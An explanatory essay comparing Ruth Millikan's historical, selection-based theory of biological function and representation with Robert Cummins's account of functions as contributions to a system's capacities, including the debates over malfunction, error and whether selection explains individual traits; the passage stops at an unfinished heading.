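# Purpose and Meaning Without Consciousness: The Theories of Ruth Millikan and Robert Cummins

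## What the two theories try to explain

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Robert Cummins each explained how a physical thing can have a function, and how its states can represent something, without appealing to conscious experience. Cummins published an account of functions in 1975 and an account of representation in 1989. Millikan covered both subjects in her 1984 book, *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. Most later theories of biological function follow one of them or were developed in response to both.

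The heart is for pumping blood, and when a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, the dance means that there are flowers in a certain direction. Both statements seem plainly true, but it is hard to say what makes them true. The heart also makes a thumping noise, yet nobody thinks it is for that. A spade or a road sign is easier to explain, because somebody made it with an end in mind. Nobody made the heart, and the bee seems not to understand its own dance. Millikan (2014), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, points out that the dancers fly back to the nectar along the same roundabout route on which they found it, while the bees that watched them fly straight there. A heart has no experiences, and although bees may have them, we seem able to tell what the dance means without knowing whether they do.

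Neither philosopher is asking what people have in mind when they use words like "function" or "represent". Critics of theories that define function by natural selection object that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing of selection. Millikan replies in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that this objection only works against an analysis of the concept. She intends her definition to be like the chemist's statement that water is H2O, a fact unknown to people who had talked about water for centuries. In *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), Cummins models his question on one from the philosophy of physics, which is what space would have to be for general relativity to be true and explanatory. He asks what representation would have to be for a particular science of cognition to be true and explanatory. His question is limited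 to the science that treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by a computer-like system, and he thinks it naive to assume that neuroscience or everyday talk about beliefs uses the same notion of representation.

### Purpose, aboutness and experience

Philosophers call the aboutness of a thought, a sentence or a picture its intentionality. The word comes from a Latin term for being directed at something, and it does not mean "done on purpose". A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the rain, even if the believer never set out to form it. The content of a state is what it represents, or how the world must be for the state to be true or satisfied. The belief that it is raining and the wish that it would rain both call for rain, the belief in order to be true and the wish in order to be satisfied. Misrepresentation is representing something as it is not, which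 is what the belief does on a dry day. (Cummins uses "intentionality" more narrowly, for ordinary beliefs and desires, and keeps "representation" for the symbols that a computational theory puts inside a system. Here the word has the wider sense.)

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone feels a pain, sees a red cup or has a sense of déjà vu.

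What a thing is for, what a state is about, and what it is like to be in that state are three separate questions. In human life, purpose, thought and feeling tend to occur together. Someone looking for her keys has a purpose, thinks about the keys, and feels some irritation. But Millikan gives cases of purpose without the other two. The stomach is for digesting food and the blink reflex is for keeping sand out of the eye, yet neither is about anything, and neither got its purpose from a mind.

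She uses these cases against Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that intentionality distinguishes the mental from everything else. Brentano was puzzled that a mental state can apparently stand in a relation to something that does not exist. A false belief, for instance, seems to correspond to a fact that is not there. Millikan answers that any purpose can have this kind of relation, since any purpose can go unfulfilled. A stomach that cannot digest is still for digesting. If she is right, half of Brentano's puzzle is not specific to minds, and the other half is to explain how some things with purposes also come to be about something.

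One might object that stomachs have purposes only by analogy with things that people design. Millikan replies that this assumes without argument that real purposes must be mental. She adds that the objection doesn't explain why the stomach would have purposes by analogy but not aboutness by analogy. Her reply shifts the burden of proof to the objector, but it doesn't establish that natural purposes are genuine. For that she needs a definition of purpose that doesn't mention minds. She tries to provide one with her notion of a proper function, which depends on what a thing's ancestors did.

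The question about aboutness also has two parts. The first is why a bee's dance means anything at all, and the second is why it means flowers and not something else. Cummins calls an answer to the first a theory of meaningfulness and an answer to the second a theory of meaning. He says the theories he examines are mainly theories of meaning, though each has an obvious consequence for meaningfulness.

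Cummins openly sets experience aside. He describes cognitive science as starting from the empirical assumption that thinking is a fairly self-contained subject, which researchers can study without first explaining moods, sensations or consciousness. He grants that consciousness still needs explaining, but leaves that problem to others for now. If nothing can be about anything without experience somewhere in the background, the assumption is false and his theory leaves out something it needs.

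### Why error is the test case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a "crude causal theory", on which a mental state of type R represents that an F is present if and only if it is always the presence of an F that causes an R. It uses an example to show how the theory fails. Cats usually cause Joan to believe that there is a cat about, but one day a small fox causes the same belief. We want to say that Joan has made a mistake. But cats are no longer the only cause of this type of state, so by the theory it doesn't represent cats. The nearest content that fits the causes is "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan's belief true. If a raccoon fools her next week, the content expands to include raccoons. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem, because the theory turns every apparent mistake into a correct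 representation of a less specific "this or that".

A belief has the content that it is sunny only if it would be false on a day that wasn't sunny. So explaining how a belief can be false and explaining what gives it its content are the same task.

Requiring a tighter causal link makes false representation harder to explain. Fred Dretske defined a relation he called indication: a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given the state and certain background conditions, has a probability of one. A state therefore cannot indicate something that is not so. Dretske concluded that a representation must be something with the *function* of indicating, because things can fail to perform their functions. Theories that derive content from functions in this way are called teleosemantic, and Millikan's is one of them. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, says that a deaf ear still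 has enabling hearing as a proper function, and that false representation is one form of unfulfilled purpose. The ear falls short of a standard, but the standard is descriptive and implies nothing about what anybody ought to do.

Explaining false belief as a kind of malfunction requires that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. The notion of function that Cummins defends does not allow this. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) holds that something functions as a pump in a system only if it is capable of pumping there. A heart too diseased to pump has no pumping function in his sense, so he cannot explain false belief this way.

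Cummins's chapter *Interpretational Semantics* (1989) treats representation as a by-product of one system's simulating another, and simulations can be more or less accurate. Galileo used geometrical figures to represent times, speeds and distances, and his figures tracked the motion of bodies well but not perfectly. Cummins counts this as misrepresentation, which for him differs only in degree from a failure to represent. He returned to the problem in his 1996 book, which Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2021) describes as designed in part to answer what cognitive error is. Both therefore agree that a theory of content has to account for mistakes, but Millikan's approach makes a false belief look more like a device that fails to perform its function, while Cummins's makes it look more like an inaccurate simulation.

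### Where aboutness starts

Some things are about other things only because people make them so. A signpost points to a town because somebody put it up to do that, and a noise is a word because speakers use it as one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes this kind of aboutness, or intentionality, as derived from the minds behind it. "Borrowed" is a safer word here, since Millikan uses "derived" for a class of proper functions. A state has original intentionality if it does not owe its intentionality to any other intentional state. If some things have only borrowed intentionality, it seems that something must have original intentionality.

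A theory of original intentionality therefore cannot rely on functions that depend on someone's intentions. A laptop's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor, but if it has that function because engineers intended it, the function depends on their thoughts and cannot help explain how thoughts are possible. Cummins uses a sundial to show how intentions can allow a function to explain why something is there. Saying that the upright piece on a sundial is there to cast a shadow that tells the time is a real explanation, because someone put it there for that reason. Now suppose that the "sundial" is a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed. Local people have told the time by it for centuries, so telling the time may well be its function, but that does not explain how the stone got there. Cummins thinks the function of hearts does not explain their presence either,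 because no agent put them there for a reason. Millikan thinks natural selection makes hearts relevantly different from the stone.

Millikan also rejects the common view that words get their meaning from the thoughts of speakers. She holds that public words and grammatical forms have functions of their own, which come from the effects that have kept speakers and hearers using them. She compares them to the bee's dance, which has the function of getting other bees to the nectar and can do so without passing a thought from one bee to another. So in her view, neither language nor thought gets its aboutness from the other.

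The main opposing view here is that aboutness comes from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines phenomenal intentionality as aboutness that consists in phenomenal consciousness. Just by having an experience as of a red cube, a person represents a red cube, with no need for a further causal link or history. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, some states have this kind of aboutness, and all other aboutness derives from it at least in part. A belief that someone holds while asleep, for instance, might get its content from a disposition to have conscious thoughts or from its connections with them. A stronger version says that all aboutness is of this kind. Many philosophers who would reject the full theory accept a much weaker version, which says only that some states have it. If the full theory is right and bees have no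 experiences, their dance is about flowers only in a sense derived from creatures that do have experiences. The theory could be true together with one like Millikan's if experience consisted in the right causal and historical links to the world. Otherwise, the two are rival accounts of the source of aboutness.

### Four families of theory, and two accounts from Cummins

Cummins found only four ideas among philosophers about what representation consists in, and was surprised that there were so few. According to similarity theories, an idea represents a cat because it is like a cat, as a picture is. According to covariance theories, a state represents what it regularly occurs with, so a structure in a frog's brain detects motion because it fires when something moves in front of the frog. According to adaptational-role theories, a state represents whatever explains why creatures kept producing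 and using states of that kind. According to functional-role theories, a state has its content because of the part it plays among the system's other states.

Cummins uses Millikan's theory as his example of the third family, and the bee's dance to show its appeal. The direction of a dance correlates with flowers no better than with many other things, such as the absence of a cloud of insecticide in that place, and flowers may not even be there very often. But the dance survived because of the occasions when watching bees did find flowers, and that makes flowers its content. Cummins admits that his own theory belongs to the fourth family, though he thinks its motivation is quite different. His list has no family based on experience, which is unsurprising because he had already set consciousness aside. A defender of the phenomenal theory would still say that he left out a family.

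Millikan has one theory that covers both functions and representation. Cummins has a separate theory for each, and neither of his tries to explain purpose. In his 1975 account of functions, the heart's function is something it can do, pumping, that helps explain something the circulatory system can do, such as carrying oxygen. Cummins says this sort of explanation doesn't involve intentions or purposes, and his later paper *Neo-teleology* attacks the popular doctrine that animals have hearts because of what hearts are for. Millikan also reads his account of functions as leaving out purpose. She observes that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, and that this may well be their function in Cummins's sense, even though clouds have no purpose.

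Cummins's 1989 account concerns representation in computing systems, with the adding machine as its standard case. It does not rest on his earlier one. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins considers requiring that a representation have a function in the system that contains it, and argues that this would rule out nothing his theory does not already rule out. He also warns that his account answers a different question from most philosophical theories of content, which are about what makes a belief or desire the one it is.

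The two theories conflict less than the literature often suggests. Millikan complains that writers on functions keep setting her against Cummins, when she considers his notion of function legitimate and useful for explaining how a system works. She uses her own to explain what the system's parts are for. They do disagree about one matter of fact, which is whether hearts' past pumping helps explain why animals have hearts now.

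## How a history of selection gives a thing a purpose

Biologists often say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Garson, a philosopher of biology, points out that this ought to puzzle us, because deterring flies is an effect of having stripes and so seems unable to explain why zebras have them. On Millikan's view it can, because the effect of stripes on earlier zebras explains why later zebras have them. Flies bit striped zebras less, so those zebras left more descendants than they otherwise would have, and the descendants inherited the stripes. Philosophers call theories built on this idea selected-effects theories. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue against these theories in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but describe them as the most widely accepted of the accounts that define a function by its causal history.

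### The definition

Millikan's full definition of a proper function takes up two chapters of her 1984 book. In 1989 Millikan gave a short version, which she calls very rough. A thing A has a proper function F only if it meets one of the two conditions below, and meeting one of them is nearly enough:

- A is a reproduction (a copy, say, or a copy of a copy) of earlier things that actually did F. They did F partly because of the properties that A shares with them through copying, and A exists because they did it.
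- A is the product of an earlier device that had F as a proper function in its circumstances, and that normally gets F done by producing something like A.

In *Millikan and Her Critics*, Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) call a thing's function "direct" if it comes from copying and "derived" if it comes from the device that produced the thing. A derived function depends on the function of the producing device, which may also be derived, but the chain has to end in something with a direct function.

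People inherit genes that build hearts much like those of their ancestors, although hearts don't copy one another. Those earlier hearts could pump blood because they had the chambers, valves and muscle that the genes passed on. Animals whose hearts pumped well lived long enough to breed, so the genes spread, and human hearts exist today partly as a result. Pumping therefore qualifies as a proper function of the heart.

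The thumping noise meets most of the same test. Earlier hearts also thumped, and they did so because of the same inherited valves and muscle. The noise fails only the requirement that it help explain why later hearts exist, because it did not help anyone's ancestors survive or have children.

Millikan means this "because" as ordinary causation running from past to present. Larry Wright, who wrote on functions in the 1970s, also held that an organ is there because of what it does, but he denied that this is just a claim about what earlier organs of its kind did. Millikan objects that he never explains how a truth about what hearts do now could cause them to be here now.

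Besides copying and helpful effects, Millikan requires that the lineage survived because of a correlation between a trait and its effect. A correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones, which means, roughly, that there were actual competitors without the trait and that they did worse. As Millikan notes in *Biofunctions*, a description that mentions only copying and helpful effects fits every stage of any cyclical process. Evaporation leads to rain and rain to more evaporation, so each round helps to bring about the next, yet rain has no purpose. Rain fails the further requirement because no rival kind of rain lost out to the present kind. This requirement is easy to miss because, as Buller observes, Millikan sometimes states her theory without mentioning selection for a trait.

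The phrase "selection for" comes from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. When animals with working hearts out-reproduced the rest, selection favoured hearts that both pump and thump. But there was selection *for* pumping only, because pumping is what helped the animals reproduce. Thumping was selected only in the sense that it came along with pumping.

An organ usually has a series of proper functions, each of which helps to bring about the next. The heart pumps, the pumping moves blood, and the blood carries oxygen to the organs. Millikan denies that any one of these is *the* function. She also deliberately leaves her notion somewhat vague. A trait may have spread because of two effects, neither of which would have been enough alone, and she sees no point in deciding how small a contribution an effect can make and still count as a function. A human infant dropped into very cold water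 stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. Selection may well have favoured this response, perhaps in a non-human ancestor. Millikan is content to say that it almost never does its job in the modern world.

### Normal conditions

Sperm are for fertilising eggs, though almost all of them die without doing so. Millikan's theory can account for this because it bases a thing's function on what the successful ones did, not on what things of its kind usually do. Only the successful sperm had descendants. Every male that produces sperm grew from an egg that a sperm fertilised, and so did his father and grandfather. The sperm that failed do nothing to explain why there are sperm today. Millikan makes a similar point about green turtles. Few hatchlings get past the waiting birds on their first dash to the sea, but those few continue the species.

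If performance can be this rare, we need a way to describe the circumstances in which a thing does what it is for. Millikan calls these Normal conditions, with a capital N to distinguish them from average ones. They depend on the 1984 definition of a Normal explanation, which Kingsbury quotes in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*. A Normal explanation is an account of how things of a certain type have historically performed their function. The performance must follow deductively from the structure of those things, conditions that were present in as many of the successful cases as possible, and laws of nature, with no more detail than the deduction needs. Normal conditions are the conditions that such an explanation has to include.

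According to Kingsbury, these conditions for the heart include the circuit of blood vessels and the electrical impulses that stimulate the muscle, but not the source of the impulses, which belongs to a longer explanation that goes further back. For a sperm, they must include an egg within reach, although few sperm ever come near one.

A thing can also succeed when conditions are not Normal. Kingsbury imagines a chameleon whose colouring has gone badly wrong, leaving it bright green on a brown log. A passer-by feels sorry for it and moves it to matching grass, where no predator sees it. The colour-changing mechanism has helped the animal escape notice by failing to match the log. Such mechanisms didn't help chameleons this way in the past, so the Normal explanation doesn't cover this case.

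Millikan uses a mouse called Amos to explain why history matters in defining "normal conditions". A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not when it is under water, short of oxygen or full of cyanide, so any statement about what mice are disposed to do needs a proviso about normal conditions. These can't be defined as the conditions in which the mouse works properly, since working properly was the thing to explain. They can't be the average conditions in the universe, which are close to empty space at absolute zero. They can't be the average conditions that mice are in, because if someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, his main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. Nor can they be the conditions that would suit him best, because those include a world without cats and a drug in his water to stop him ageing. The remaining candidate seems to be the conditions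 in which the dispositions of mice actually helped mice to survive, and we have to look at the past to find out what those were.

This argument is useful because it applies to more than one rival theory. Anyone who defines a thing's function by what it would "normally" do has to explain what "normally" means, and Millikan shows that several obvious answers fail.

### How something new can have a function

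A thing with no ancestors can't have a direct proper function. This looks like a serious limitation, since animals often do new things and people have thoughts that nobody has had before. Millikan addresses it by looking at the device that produces the new behavior or thought.

Millikan's usual example is the chameleon, whose skin contains a mechanism for rearranging pigment. The mechanism was selected for making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, not for making it brown or green. She calls this a relational proper function, because the mechanism has to produce a relation between two things. She compares it to an adding machine, which may return 237 one time and 257,000 the next but does the same thing both times, which is to add the numbers put in.

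When the chameleon sits on a surface with an unusual pattern of green and brown blotches, the mechanism has the job of producing skin with those blotches. Millikan calls this an adapted proper function, and it lasts only as long as the animal stays there. The skin pattern may be one that no chameleon has ever displayed, so it isn't a copy of anything and has no direct function. But the mechanism produces skin patterns to hide the animal from predators, so the pattern has a derived proper function of hiding the animal.

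Learning works in the same way. A baby sea otter learns what to eat from its mother, and the mechanism for this learning has the relational function of getting the baby to eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the baby acquires a state whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins. A baby whose mother prefers abalones acquires a state with a different derived function. Selection need not have favoured eating urchins specifically. Mechanisms can also produce further mechanisms, as when an animal learns a new way of sorting things and then uses it to form beliefs, and Millikan sets no limit to the number of layers. She thinks explicit human purposes get their functions this way.

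A thing can have a derived function without being able to perform it. If the pigment mechanism misfires and produces grey skin on a green leaf, the grey skin still has the function of hiding the chameleon, but hides it poorly. Millikan attaches some importance to this because it means new things can be defective as well as old ones.

Millikan says that we should describe a function in the most general terms that still give the same explanation of how it works. This rule is meant to stop people from inventing a function for anything by describing what its producer does in sufficiently general terms. Her example comes from Sober. Fruit flies that live under heat stress for many generations evolve thicker skins, which would also protect them against cold. Both philosophers say that the function is insulation, since the skin blocks the flow of heat by the same means in either direction. The ancestors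 did insulate themselves, though only against heat, so the definition holds. However, the rule makes a thing's function depend partly on what counts as the same explanation, and people may reasonably disagree about that in complicated cases.

### The argument from the diseased heart

Millikan brings in history mainly because things can have functions they are unable to perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its biological purpose. Cummins's account does not allow for such a function, and Millikan thinks that every theory that appeals only to present abilities will have the same problem. She reviews the ways people have tried to avoid it.

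One way to explain why a diseased heart has the function of pumping is to say that hearts typically pump and that it is still a heart. But this doesn't explain why a heart that can't pump belongs in the same category as those that can. It also assumes that typical members of a category perform its function, which isn't always so. The typical mating display, for example, may well attract no mate.

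Millikan rejects the idea that a broken item belongs to its category because it resembles the working ones. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. Conversely, a can opener designed on an entirely new principle might look like no earlier can opener and fail to open cans, but it would still be a can opener.

Other writers treat successful cases as central and stretch the definition to cover failures. Wright, for instance, held that a creature's behavior is for the sake of a goal if the behavior tends to bring the goal about and happens because of that tendency. Millikan thinks that any threshold for how strong the tendency must be would be arbitrary. She also thinks that stretching a definition misrepresents what a failure is. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective one, whereas a diseased heart is defective but still clearly a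 heart.

The historical explanation is simpler. Regardless of what it can do now, the diseased heart is a heart because it comes from a lineage of hearts, and it is for pumping because pumping kept that lineage going.

When Millikan calls proper functions normative, she means only that they set a measure from which actual things can depart, so calling a thing "defective" need not express disapproval. An average is a norm in this sense, and so is the regularity behind the remark that with such a sky it ought to be sunny tomorrow, though proper functions are a different kind of norm from either. The word "proper" doesn't imply approval either, since she took it from the Latin *proprius*, meaning "one's own". Parts of a virus have proper functions too, and saying so expresses no approval of the virus.

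The argument makes a good case that descent can settle which category a broken thing belongs to, and that present abilities can't. But descent is not the same as selection. Someone could group hearts by ancestry and then say that the function of the whole group is whatever its members regularly contribute to their owners today. The diseased heart would then have the function of pumping, without any appeal to past selection. *Rethinking Functions* (2024) defends an account that someone could combine with this grouping, on which an effect is a function if it contributes to an organism's goals regularly enough, and matters enough, for selection to be able to act on it. Selection can then favour an effect because it is a function, whereas Millikan would say that the effect is a function because selection favoured it. So the case for her version can't rest on malfunction alone. It also needs her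 claim that a thing's function helps to explain why the thing exists, which a contribution made only in the present could not do.

### What kind of definition this is

Millikan compares her definition to the discovery that water is H2O, and doesn't offer it as an analysis of what people mean. The comparison relies on a traditional distinction between three kinds of definition. A stipulative definition states how a writer will use a word. A descriptive definition reports the features people go by when they apply the word, and a theoretical definition identifies what those features are signs of. Millikan would accept her definition of "proper function" as a stipulation if necessary, since her other theories need only the notion itself. But she thinks it is also, roughly, a theoretical definition of purpose.

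She limits the claim to sentences of the form "the function of the heart is to pump". It does not apply to statements such as "a rock functions as a paperweight", which she thinks Cummins's account fits better.

The search for a theoretical definition can reveal that a term covers several unrelated things, as when "jade" turned out to name two chemically different minerals. Millikan claims that "has a function" mostly covers a single kind of thing. On her account, organs, instinctive behaviours, customs, words and tools all exist partly because of something their predecessors did, or are products of things that do. This is a claim about the actual world, so she does not accept imaginary counterexamples. The best known is an exact double of a person that forms by pure chance, whose heart would have no function on her theory. She replies that the intricate workings of a body are a sign of purpose,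 as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, and that a sign can occur without the thing it is a sign of.

The comparison with water protects Millikan from one sort of objection but exposes her to another. Chemists could show that H2O really is what fills the lakes. If selection does not explain why creatures have the organs they do, Millikan's definition describes nothing, however well it matches our judgements about hearts. Cummins held that selection does not explain this nine years before her book appeared.

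### Cummins's objection

Fresh water constantly seeps into the single-celled organisms called protozoans. Many of them would burst without a contractile vacuole, a small sac that collects the excess water and expels it. Cummins argued in *Functional Analysis* that it misunderstands evolution to say they have vacuoles because expelling water kept their ancestors alive. Some protozoans that live in the sea also have contractile vacuoles, although they face the opposite problem and have no excess water to expel, so the vacuole must do something different for them. Yet the explanation of why it is there, he says, is almost certainly the same for both groups. He concludes that the processes that put vacuoles into protozoans do not depend on what vacuoles do.

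The example illustrates a general argument. Whether an organism has a certain structure depends on the genetic plan it inherits, and plans change by mutation, which occurs regardless of what would be useful. If a change is helpful, more organisms may inherit the plan, and if it is harmful, fewer will. But in Cummins's view, selection can eliminate a plan but cannot alter it. Selection may therefore explain why protozoans of the sort that have vacuoles still exist, but not why those protozoans have vacuoles.

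The marine protozoans are less of a problem for Millikan than they first appear. If they inherited their vacuoles from freshwater ancestors, then those ancestors' use of them to expel water helps to explain why both groups have vacuoles, as Cummins's premise requires, and the two groups differ only in what happened later. Millikan discusses organs that no longer do what selection once favoured them for, and finds it sensible to count an effect as a proper function only if the organ was selected for it and still sometimes has it. On that rule the marine vacuole would have lost its old function, and may have gained a new one if selection has since kept it for some other reason. The example does show that what an organ does now can't explain why it is there, but Millikan agrees.

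The general argument needs a different answer, which Millikan gives in *Biofunctions*, where she says that Cummins "may" have made an error. If a trait was selected for, at least some of the ancestors that had it would not have survived or reproduced without it. Without those ancestors, the present animal and its traits would not exist. So the trait's past effects are among the causes of its presence today. The genetic plan is also a cause, but nothing has only one cause.

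Under this definition, pumping can be a function of freckles only if earlier freckles pumped. They did not, so pumping is not a function of a woman's freckles, even though an ancestor's pumping heart helps to explain why she exists and therefore why her freckles do.

Even so, Cummins could accept every causal claim in Millikan's reply. He already allows that selection may explain why creatures with vacuoles still exist, but he denies that it explains why those creatures have vacuoles. Philosophers later argued at length over whether these are separate questions.

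### Does selection explain the traits of individuals?

Sober reached a conclusion close to Cummins's in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, describes Sober's question as whether natural selection explains why a particular organism has an adaptation rather than that same organism lacking it. Sober argues that it doesn't. Selection can explain why a population of giraffes consists of long-necked animals rather than other, short-necked ones, but it can't explain why any given giraffe has a long neck.

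Helgeson sets out Sober's reasoning with a small example. Two organisms that reproduce without mating have different versions of a trait. Selection favours the first version, so the organism that has it survives and leaves one offspring, Ann. If selection had favoured the second version, the other organism would have survived and left a different offspring, Bob. Selection therefore explains why Ann exists and Bob doesn't. But in this example Ann could not have been born with Bob's version of the trait if selection had gone the other way, because she would not have been born at all.

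Karen Neander, who defended a selected-effects theory, replied to Sober from 1988 onwards. She took him to be treating selection as a sieve, which only removes things that mutation has already made. In her view, selection is cumulative. When it spreads a useful variant through a population, it creates many more carriers in which another useful mutation may occur, which makes complicated organs more likely to arise. This seems a good answer to Cummins, who said that the character of genetic plans is "utterly independent" of the success of the organisms that have them. A plan for an eye results from many mutations, and the later ones would probably never have combined with the earlier ones if the earlier ones had not spread.

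The point that selection does more than sift is a weaker answer to Sober. Helgeson accepts the point but finds nothing in Sober's argument that depends on selection being only a sieve. Ann's case depends on who gets born, and it would be the same however creative selection had been beforehand.

Critics have questioned the assumption that Ann could not have had a different parent, which philosophers call origin essentialism. It is less obvious for creatures that mate, since selection might change only one parent, and it is then unclear whether the offspring would be a different individual or the same one with a different trait. Many writers have counted it against Sober's position that it depends on this question. Helgeson argues that Sober's opponents depend on it just as much. To show that selection explains why Ann has her trait rather than lacking it, they must describe a history in which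 she lacks it and give a reason for thinking that the creature in that history is Ann. We ordinarily settle such questions by continuity. A man who took the subway to work might have walked and arrived later, and he would be the same man because the two stories share his life up to that morning. But two evolutionary histories that separate before Ann's birth share no part of her life.

In *The negative view of natural selection* (2012), Jonathan Birch challenges a different part of the argument, its test for whether one thing is relevant to explaining another. He prefers a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which supports the view that selection can help explain an individual's traits. Helgeson replies that anyone answering Sober's exact question must still say what makes the organism the same.

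Helgeson also suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions. Neander and others often ask why an organism has an adaptation, without the "rather than". If that is what they want to know, they and Sober could each be right about their own question.

Millikan's definition requires that a particular heart exist because earlier hearts pumped, and it does not contain Sober's "rather than" either. Sober's own reasoning helps her, because he holds that if selection had gone differently enough, the animal would never have existed, and neither would its heart. So she can accept his conclusion and keep her theory. But she can't accept Cummins's stronger claim that the effects of hearts are causally irrelevant to the presence of hearts. The case for that claim looks weak once we consider many generations instead of one.

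### When selection is complicated

A more recent objection accepts that selection explains traits but doubts that selected effects capture the explanation. Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2021) argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions* that the theory was developed around a simple picture of selection, and that in more complex cases its definitions leave out the information that explains the trait. Millikan herself describes a case that might raise this problem. Some traits become less useful as they become more common, so they persist only in balance with their alternatives. To explain how common such a trait is, we need to know not only what good it does but also what the alternatives are and how many individuals have them. Millikan tentatively suggests that the trait has a proper function, but only while it is rare.

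Kingsbury replied in 2023 that Christie and colleagues mistake the aims of the theory, and that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a proper function. This fits Millikan's wording fairly well, since she requires only that past performances be among the causes of a thing. But the reply leaves open a question that Dewey asks in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*. If selected effects are only one of several factors needed to explain why a trait is common, what justifies singling them out as its function? Millikan's general answer is that the notion of proper function is justified by its usefulness in other theories, above all her theory of representation. Christie and colleagues, however, think the theory's assumptions about selection are least likely to be true in the case of representation.

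## How explaining a system gives its parts functions

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins argues that when biologists say what an organ is for, they are explaining what the whole animal can do. The heart's function helps to explain how blood gets round the body, and would do so however the heart came to be there. Cummins does not think functions explain why animals have the organs they do, because he denies that selection explains this.

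He reaches this view by rejecting two assumptions. He says that nearly everyone who had written about functions since Carl Hempel's essay of 1959 made both of them, usually without any defence:

- Scientists say what a thing's function is in order to explain why the thing is there.
- A thing performs its function by having certain effects on the system that contains it, and these effects help the system to carry on some activity or stay in some condition.

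Together they imply that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood.

### Explaining the wrong thing

Hempel tried to turn this into a logical argument. An animal is working properly, which it can do only if its blood circulates. If it had a heart, its blood would circulate. Therefore it has a heart. Hempel saw that the conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might be circulating the blood. Adding the premise that *only* a heart could do it would make the argument valid, but that premise is false, since surgeons have kept blood moving with artificial pumps.

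Ernest Nagel accepted the stronger premise. He used the example of chlorophyll, which, as far as anyone knows, green plants need for photosynthesis. A defender of Nagel might add that hearts are also necessary in normal circumstances, when no surgeon has intervened. Cummins answers that the function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, even though in normal circumstances his right kidney could do this alone.

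Cummins thinks the problem isn't only logical, because even a good inference may not explain its conclusion. We can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, we can infer that a plant contains chlorophyll from the fact that it photosynthesises, because chlorophyll is part of our best explanation of photosynthesis. The chlorophyll helps explain what the plant does, and philosophers who made the first assumption had this backwards.

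This is a strong argument against explaining an organ's presence by its current effects. It doesn't affect Millikan, who explains the presence of today's hearts by what earlier hearts did.

### The regress

The second assumption has a separate problem. A heart has many effects, and a theory has to say which count as its function. Every effect helps to keep the system in some condition, so doing that isn't enough to make an effect a function. The beating of the heart keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, and the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis.

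Hempel's proposal was that the effects must help to keep the organism in "proper working order". But Cummins points out that a thing is in working order when it can perform its functions. The proposal therefore says that pumping is the heart's function if it helps the animal to perform the animal's function. Perhaps animals have no functions, in which case the proposal gives the heart none either. If they do have functions, we need to explain those in the same way, by the function of some still larger system. Either the explanations never end or they end in a function that nobody has explained. (Cummins calls theories of this sort "selected-effects" theories, because the theorist selects the effects that count. He doesn't mean theories like Millikan's.)

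One way to stop the regress is to name the favoured activity without calling it a function. Staying alive and healthy is an obvious candidate, but in some kinds of salmon the sex organs kill the fish by performing their function. Conversely, adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people to lose harmful fat, but that is not its function. A better candidate is helping the species to survive, and Cummins agrees that this fits much of what evolutionary biologists say. But suppose that pigeons had no serious predators, plenty of food and no need to migrate, so that flying only wasted energy. We would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly, and biologists would still want to know how the wings do this.

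Millikan could say the same about the wings, since flying did help earlier pigeons. The example counts against theories that define a function by its present usefulness. Cummins also objects more generally that even an accurate list of favoured effects wouldn't explain why anybody calls them functions.

### Two ways to explain what something can do

Cummins's own account starts from dispositions. Sugar has a disposition to dissolve, meaning it would dissolve if put in water. Most things would not, so something special about sugar must explain why it does. Cummins describes two strategies for explaining a disposition.

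One way to explain a disposition is to bring it under a general law, which Cummins calls subsumption. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, is "elevancy", the tendency of some objects to rise in water of their own accord. An object with mass *m* that keeps water out of a volume *V* is elevant if *m*/*V* is less than *ρ*, the density of water. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, which is *ρVg*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. The object weighs only *mg*, so when someone holding it under water lets go, a net upward force of (*ρV* − *m*)*g* makes it rise. This explanation needs no special law about elevant objects, only laws that apply to all objects and the fact that this one has a low density.

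The other strategy is to analyse the disposition into simpler ones. For example, an assembly line can produce a car although nobody working on it could build one alone. We explain this by dividing production into tasks that individual workers or machines can do and that produce a car when done in the right order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one we mention in explaining what the line can do. If the line also makes vans, one of his abilities might matter for the vans but not for the cars.

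Cummins finds the same strategy in many places. A circuit diagram breaks down what a device can do into what its components can do, with lines to show how they connect. Physiologists divide an animal into a circulatory system, a nervous system and so on, and then divide each of these into organs. The psychologist John Watson tried to explain how a rat runs a maze as a chain of conditioned responses, each triggered by the previous response or by something the rat met as a result of it. Cummins thinks Watson's analysis had limited value but says psychologists kept the strategy.

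The strategies work together. Ideally, biologists keep analysing until they reach capacities simple enough for general laws to explain, such as those of a muscle fibre. Cummins says it becomes appropriate to talk about functions when someone uses the analytical strategy.

### The definition

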